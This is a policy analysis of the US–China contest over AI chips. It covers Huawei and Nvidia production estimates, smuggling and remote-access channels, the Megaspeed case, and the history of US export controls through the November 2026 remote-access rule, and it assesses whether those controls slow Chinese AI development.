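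The United States can act at each of the first five steps. Nvidia is an American company, and chip factories everywhere depend on American equipment. Washington used this dependence to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Other governments can do less. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes countries where a company has its headquarters from countries where the work takes place. For instance, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations in Switzerland account for only one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor local operations give a government control by themselves.

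A war or blockade could also stop TSMC's production, even if no government restricted exports. China would probably suffer more than the United States, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times the American level. China has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which chipmaking machines need in small amounts.

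Electricity may be China's main advantage in hardware. Yew and Wen argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) that China's huge expansion of power generation could help narrow the gap with the US. But electricity is of limited use without good chips. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with up to 286 megawatts for AI. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

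### China's own supply chain

Huawei designs the Ascend, China's leading AI chip, and increasingly relies on SMIC to make it. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba design competing chips. CXMT and the smaller XMC are starting to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production at 800,000, which would be about half of that total.

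Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use an older kind of lithography that needs several passes to print fine patterns, which is slower and more prone to error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

SMIC does not disclose its yield, the share of dies that work, but Huawei's designs suggest that yield is a problem. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer:

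yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei's latest Ascend chip, the 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous year's 910C. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with about 45 percent of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to increase the share that work, since TSMC had reportedly made many of the larger ones.

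High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest bottleneck in China's AI chip production. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, far more than Huawei has the memory for. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

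Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips. About 750,000 of them use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply, and 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The other 510,000, about a third of the total, are only partly domestic because they depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI compares the two companies in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same total rated processing power.

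| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Low-precision operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

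Nvidia's advantage in total compute comes from making more chips and from making each one more powerful:

5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9 times as many chips

(23 million ÷ 5.9 million) ÷ (880,000 ÷ 1.5 million) ≈ 6.6 times the power per chip

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26 times the compute

Huawei thus produces a little under 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei compares better on memory speed, where its 950DT matches Nvidia's B300 per dollar. Memory speed is usually what limits how fast a model can write long answers.

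Huawei will need more Chinese memory once the foreign stockpile is gone. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power to rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable memory should shrink from 73 times to 11 times over the same period. But Nvidia's newer chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from nearly three times in 2026, offsetting much of Huawei's gain in memory.

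Chinese companies' own claims are more favorable. Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The H200 is an improved H100, so even if this result holds in general use, Iluvatar would still be well behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The think tank CFR cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100. By its specifications, the newer 950 has only about half an H100's arithmetic speed, so Huawei seems to have given up some speed to produce chips in quantity.

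Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 in one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Data travelling between distant chips in that system will have to pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but found too little evidence from real use to say how much of the gap they close.

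Software is another handicap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Meituan did better with LongCat 2.0, which Gul reported was trained entirely on Chinese chips. Huawei had trained PanGu-α on its own chips in 2021, but stopped training early. Meituan's success shows that Chinese hardware can now be used to train a large model through to release, though this doesn't prove the hardware is competitive, because a company with few alternatives may accept a slower and more expensive run.

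The domestic market is nonetheless growing quickly. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55 percent, Tom's Hardware reported. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese products to take nearly 90 percent of the high-end AI chip market in 2026. These shares are a poor measure of China's computing power, because Nvidia's share of recorded sales can fall while China continues to obtain smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

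### Each country's share of the world's compute

The newest estimate comes from a customs-based database that Epoch AI introduced in October 2026. Using trade records and data on Chinese production, Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Its earlier count of known clusters, which are large groups of connected chips, found about three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. China's share did not necessarily fall between the two estimates, because the earlier count leaves out undiscovered clusters and customs records can miss chips that smugglers have mislabelled.

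A third calculation supports the lower figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts its median estimate of smuggled chips at about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and 3 percent of the world's. Those shares imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's compute.

China is closer to the United States in data-centre capacity than in AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues counted 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States, which puts China at 43 percent of the American total, but China's AI compute is only about 14 percent of America's. Data centres also do ordinary computing, which explains some of the difference, and weaker chips are probably another reason. The count for China is uncertain, as published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

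All these shares are based on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead assigns chips to their owners, and by that measure five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Neither method shows who uses the chips, so servers that a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share under either.

### Four ways to get compute

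Chinese companies get compute by buying foreign chips legally, buying Chinese ones, renting chips abroad (remote access) and buying smuggled ones.

Legal purchases have depended on what both governments allow, and by late 2026 China's own government was a major obstacle. China imported Nvidia H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s between 2024 and April 2025, when the United States restricted their sale. Washington has allowed sales of the more powerful H200 since December 2025, but Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

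Remote access was generally legal, even to chips in the United States, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that Chinese customers renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already raise China's total by over 60 percent. A 60 percent increase would give China control of about 16 percent of the world's AI compute instead of 10. The estimate's weak point is that King has to assume the share rented.

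Smuggling, unlike remote access, physically brings the chips into China in breach of US rules. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace the probable routes. These include purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

| Channel | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
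|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase and Chinese chips | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Foreign parts in Chinese chips |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | How much goes undetected |
| Remote access | Could add over 60 percent to the compute China owns | How much cloud compute Chinese customers rent |

The first figure follows from Epoch AI's statement that known smuggling allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

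Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably" make up almost half of China's AI compute. The other estimates allow a rough check. China's own chips come to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents (1.2 million plus 660,000), and rentals at 60 percent would add another 1.1 million:

(0.66 + 1.1) ÷ (1.9 + 1.1) ≈ 59 percent

If rentals added only 30 percent, the share would be about 50 percent. Grunewald's figure also dates from November 2026, after most of a year in which Huawei was increasing production, so "almost half" is believable. This check's total of 3 million is close to the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (90 percent range 1.8 to 4.8 million). ChinaTalk attributes most of its total to Chinese companies' chips and remote access, and puts less weight on smuggling than Epoch AI does.

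The analysts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they build on one another's work. Grunewald co-wrote an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security, and both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk used it.

### How much is smuggled

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips worth 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch discounts this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that 25 percent of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Across that range, each chip in a known case represents between ten and 1.25 smuggled chips, so this assumption alone can change the estimate eightfold.

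The second method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Sales per seller are very uncertain, with a range of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000. Combining them produced the 660,000 estimate.

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis write that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power in total have ended up in China. They compare factory shipments with the chips they can find in data centres outside China, and conclude that the missing chips went to China. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figure because much of the data is private and sold to subscribers.

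Nanos and colleagues' public evidence is a mismatch in trade records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

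Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar but smaller mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade records are good evidence that large flows exist, but they don't show what is inside a server, so they are a poor way to count chips.

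The 1.5 gigawatts can be compared only roughly with Epoch AI's figure. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in a case involving $2.5 billion of diverted servers. Epoch AI estimates that these servers amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Grunewald writes that they would need over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 2 million H100-equivalents, or fewer if many of the chips are older and less efficient. That estimate is above the top of Epoch AI's range, but Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis published almost a year later.

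Even the larger estimates of smuggled chips are small next to what American companies own. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and compares this to one or two leading AI supercomputers. One such supercomputer could still determine whether a Chinese lab can train a frontier model. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes this.

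### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, shows how hard it is to tell rental from smuggling. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and it rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000.

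Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over concerns about diversion (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*), but the listing doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China.

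The dispute also affects estimates of chip diversion. Epoch AI counted the 50,000 missing chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents, almost 40 percent of all the alleged diversion in its database. If Nvidia has since found them, the total falls to about 171,000. But The Information's sources say a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, possibly including some of the 50,000.

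In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His testimony makes it hard to keep arguing that smuggling is a myth, but it does not settle whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 300,000 or 2 million.

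Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues add that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused related loans, so the crackdown on smuggling was also shrinking the supply of chips that Chinese companies could rent.

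## Export controls: how the rules work and whether they slow China

The United States has changed its rules on exporting AI chips to China almost every year since October 2022, sometimes to loosen them. China has added restrictions of its own, and by November 2026 it was blocking large imports of a chip that the United States was willing to let companies sell there.

### Threshold, licence and review

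Each US control on AI chips combines a performance threshold, a licence requirement and a review policy. The threshold determines which chips the control covers. The licence requirement forbids anyone to send a covered chip to certain countries or buyers without permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The review policy sets how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial they normally refuse, and under case-by-case review they weigh each application against set conditions. The US government can therefore open or close a market without changing the threshold.

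The main threshold is a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Bit length is included because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100 carries out 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100's is about 15,800.

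The October 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, and extended the licence requirement to companies outside China with a Chinese parent. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just under a limit of 3.2 for chips of that speed. But its memory is faster than the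 H100's, so it is good at running models that have already been trained.

| Chip | TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free to sell until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free to sell until April 2025, licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
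| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) targeted the supply chain for China's own chips by restricting high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200

On 15 January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a chip export rule that covered the whole world, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It let 18 close allies buy chips freely, kept China shut out, and limited most other countries to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but two days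 before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. American companies and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

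Policy on the H20 reversed even faster. The government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July, after Jensen Huang had lobbied the White House, Nvidia said it would get licences. Trump announced in August that the company would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. By then, Chinese officials were telling buyers to avoid the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October.

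Trump went further in December 2025 and offered China the H200, whose TPP is more than six times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, put this into law by changing only the review policy. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify that:

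- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips;
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own users and keep out unauthorised remote ones;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

The government also wanted 25 percent of the proceeds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government could have the chips sent through the United States first and charge an import tariff. This detour "infuriated China hawks", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese customers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

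In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which need a licence for controlled chips just as their parents do. The guidance did not stop those companies from renting chips from other owners.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers the rental of remote access to advanced chips. The bureau dated its press release 15 November, filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), incorrectly gave the effective date as 16 November. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

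Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

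Significant means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster 2.7 times the size of the rental limit. A lab that rented just under the limit could still complete V3's 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months, but a run on V4-Pro's scale would take more than a year at the same efficiency. The limit therefore lets Chinese companies run models and train small ones abroad, but it slows frontier training.

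Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporters report on them. The bureau threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion. It also made it harder for chip factories to accept advanced designs from customers in restricted countries, and finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

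The remote-access requirement does not cover recommender systems, the software that picks videos for social media users or products for shoppers. This exception may be hard to police, because ByteDance needs many chips for its recommender systems and the same chips can train a language model at other times. Morrison Foerster also finds some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the rule may end up in court.

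The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen this before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The gap was already known, and the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The Megaspeed scandal therefore probably explains the rule's timing better than any new discovery about rented chips.

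### How China has responded

China controls materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need, and it has restricted their export in response to US trade measures. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its restrictions on memory and equipment, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to stop work at a Chicago factory.

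China took its largest step on 9 October 2025, shortly after the United States had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to trade many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, wherever the goods were made. Officials would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. The United States had used the same legal idea against Huawei in 2020, when it claimed authority over foreign chips made with American tools. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year, which showed that Beijing could make Washington suspend a control.

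China has also responded by refusing the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied. Lutnick had just said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that the remark offended senior officials in Beijing. In September the regulator issued its order against a second Nvidia chip. In 2026 the government withheld approval for large imports of the H200, although Chinese technology companies wanted them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

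Beijing has so far responded to the November rule only with statements. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure. Trump was leaving for Asia that week and expected to meet Xi, which gave both sides a reason to wait.

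### Why Nvidia stopped selling

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in China in the previous quarter.

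China's import restrictions are one likely reason Nvidia did not send more H200s. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong were still waiting. The 600,000 figure looks high compared with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the quarter's sales come to about 80,000 chips, and 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Even a much smaller stockpile would have given Nvidia little reason to send more.

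The timing suggests that American politics drove the halt. Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, and the rule on remote access had come out the previous day. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first chair, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the market. Nvidia had little to gain from defending a small trade that both governments might end. Huang returned as chief executive within days and soon defended licensed sales again, so the halt may not last.

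Nvidia's halt on server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries goes further than the November rule, which only requires a licence for such shipments. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026).

### The case for controls

The argument for the controls rests on four premises:

1. Building frontier models takes a great deal of compute.
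2. China cannot soon replace the chips it is denied.
3. The rules bind in practice, so Chinese labs end up with less compute than they would otherwise have.
4. The resulting delay is worth what it costs the United States and its partners.

Anyone who rejects one of these has reason to reject the policy, at least in its present form. Most public debate has been about the first, because of DeepSeek.

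### Efficiency and the need for compute

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them, and used an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta had used for a model no stronger. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed or no longer mattered, but V3 is better evidence that Washington set the 2022 threshold badly than that a lab can do without good chips. The H800's slower links also left less of each chip for computation, because DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of its 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips.

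Efficiency also helps the labs with the most chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them on much larger clusters, and DeepSeek itself went on to train V4-Pro with almost three times as much compute. But efficiency does limit how long controls can keep a particular ability from China. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, Chinese labs will eventually reach that level on whatever chips they have. Controls can then keep China behind the newest models, but they can only delay it from matching today's. Officials who promise to deny China a specific capability, such as automated hacking, are promising too much.

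Chinese labs have said repeatedly that they are short of compute. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his company's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Tencent spent less than planned in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips. These companies have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses a weaker model and may persuade Beijing to allow imports. But their behaviour fits what they say. Moonshot, for example, gave up revenue by turning away paying customers in July 2026.

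The first premise holds up well for training the newest models and even better for running them at scale.

### Whether China can replace the chips

Huawei makes a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and a shortage of memory will hold it back for years. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory matter most in limiting its output. If SMIC could buy EUV machines, a ban on finished chips would probably become much less effective within a few years.

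Huang objects that the controls give Huawei a protected home market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales* (2026) contrasts him with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who opposes US sales to China of powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Each man's position suits his company, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

Huang's objection has some merit. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia and had little reason to have their engineers work with Huawei's difficult software. Now they do, and Meituan has trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips. But Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips since 2014, and it turned away the H20 and most H200s when it could have had them. Selling chips to China can keep it dependent only if Beijing lets companies buy them. By late 2026, Beijing would have kept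 Huawei's market largely protected whatever Washington did.

Beijing's refusal of H200s is also awkward for supporters of controls. If China will not take the chips, the American rules are not keeping them out, and lifting the restrictions on them would change little. Chinese leaders may have judged that Huawei's chips and rented American ones were enough. They may also have accepted slower models for some years in exchange for independence. The remote-access rule will test the first explanation, because it threatens the supply of rented chips.

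Whether the second premise is true therefore depends mostly on what "soon" means. On present evidence, the premise is sound for the rest of this decade but doubtful after that.

### Whether the rules bind

Smuggled and rented chips probably make up about half of the compute that Chinese labs use, but the controls still work to the extent that China has less compute than it would have bought freely. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few smaller markets under the same restrictions had brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. China now has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, or perhaps 16 percent with rented chips. If it would otherwise have had about 22 percent, the controls have reduced the chips in China by roughly half and the compute it can use by a little over a quarter. This estimate is crude because Chinese companies were stockpiling before the 2023 figure and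 might not have kept up their share.

A shortfall in compute can be turned into a delay. If frontier training runs grow by a factor g each year, a lab with k times less compute than it would otherwise have falls behind by:

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Frontier training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year. With rented chips, k is 22 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.4, and the delay is a little under three months. Without rented chips, k is 2.2 and the delay is just over six months. On these numbers, a remote-access rule that worked perfectly would roughly double the delay the controls cause.

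The formula probably overstates the delay. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which the formula implies would create a lag of more than 15 months, but the measured lag is three to six months. Chinese labs must be making up the difference, for example by copying published methods, learning from American models' outputs or putting a larger share of their chips into training. These measures would also reduce the effect of losing chips.

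Prices give a more direct test, because the same chip should cost more in China than elsewhere if the rules restrict supply. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that black-market sellers in China were asking about 50 percent more for servers with Nvidia's B200 than American buyers paid. That premium hurts a start-up but does not stop a rich company that is determined to buy, so at the margin the controls have done more to raise the price of chips than to block their purchase.

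Exporters and data centres must also find out who their real customers are, and this is where enforcement is weakest. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and described Fleet Intelligence, new software meant to detect it. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment. None of these bills had become law by early December.

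### What the delay costs

The most visible cost is lost revenue. Besides the $4.5 billion charge, Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". But AI chips are scarce because factories, packaging plants and memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia can sell most of its chips to other customers, so it loses less than the value of the forgone Chinese orders. If supply ever catches up with demand, the loss will grow.

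At the hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties showed little concern for Nvidia's Chinese revenue and worried instead about national security. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits by "putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, also said that national security had been "jeopardized".

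The harm from Chinese retaliation is harder to estimate and may be larger. A rare earth cutoff can stop car factories and arms makers that have nothing to do with AI. Since October 2025, American officials have had to consider that risk whenever they tighten a rule, which may be why Lutnick hesitated over Megaspeed. The controls also hurt other countries. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and its government has told operators to obey the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Analysts there expect slower growth. Washington proposed a cap, dropped it and then imposed a licence requirement, which gives governments affected by the rules a reason to want a second supplier.

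A delay of a few months matters a great deal if AI is about to speed up its own development, or if the United States uses the time to fix weaknesses that hostile hackers could exploit. It matters much less if progress continues at a steady pace and the lead brings no lasting advantage. Whether or not the delay matters, having fewer chips also limits how many copies of a model China can run, and so how much work its companies, researchers and military can hand over to AI. That limit lasts as long as the shortage does, even if the best Chinese model is nearly as good as the best American one.

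The fourth premise is the weakest because it depends on forecasts about AI that the export data cannot settle, though it may well be true.

### Why a steady lag decides little

The lag between Chinese and American models does not show what the export controls did, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without them. Opponents of the controls correctly point out that the lag has not clearly grown since 2022, and supporters correctly reply that China has not caught up.

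The trend in Chinese labs' lag behind US labs cannot alone show whether export controls slow China. Suppose the lag stayed at seven months under the controls but would have fallen to two with free access to chips. The controls would then have added five months to the lag, but it would also have stayed flat if they had done nothing and both countries had improved at the same speed. The lag could even shrink while the controls were working, if Chinese labs were gaining quickly for other reasons, such as better engineers or more money.

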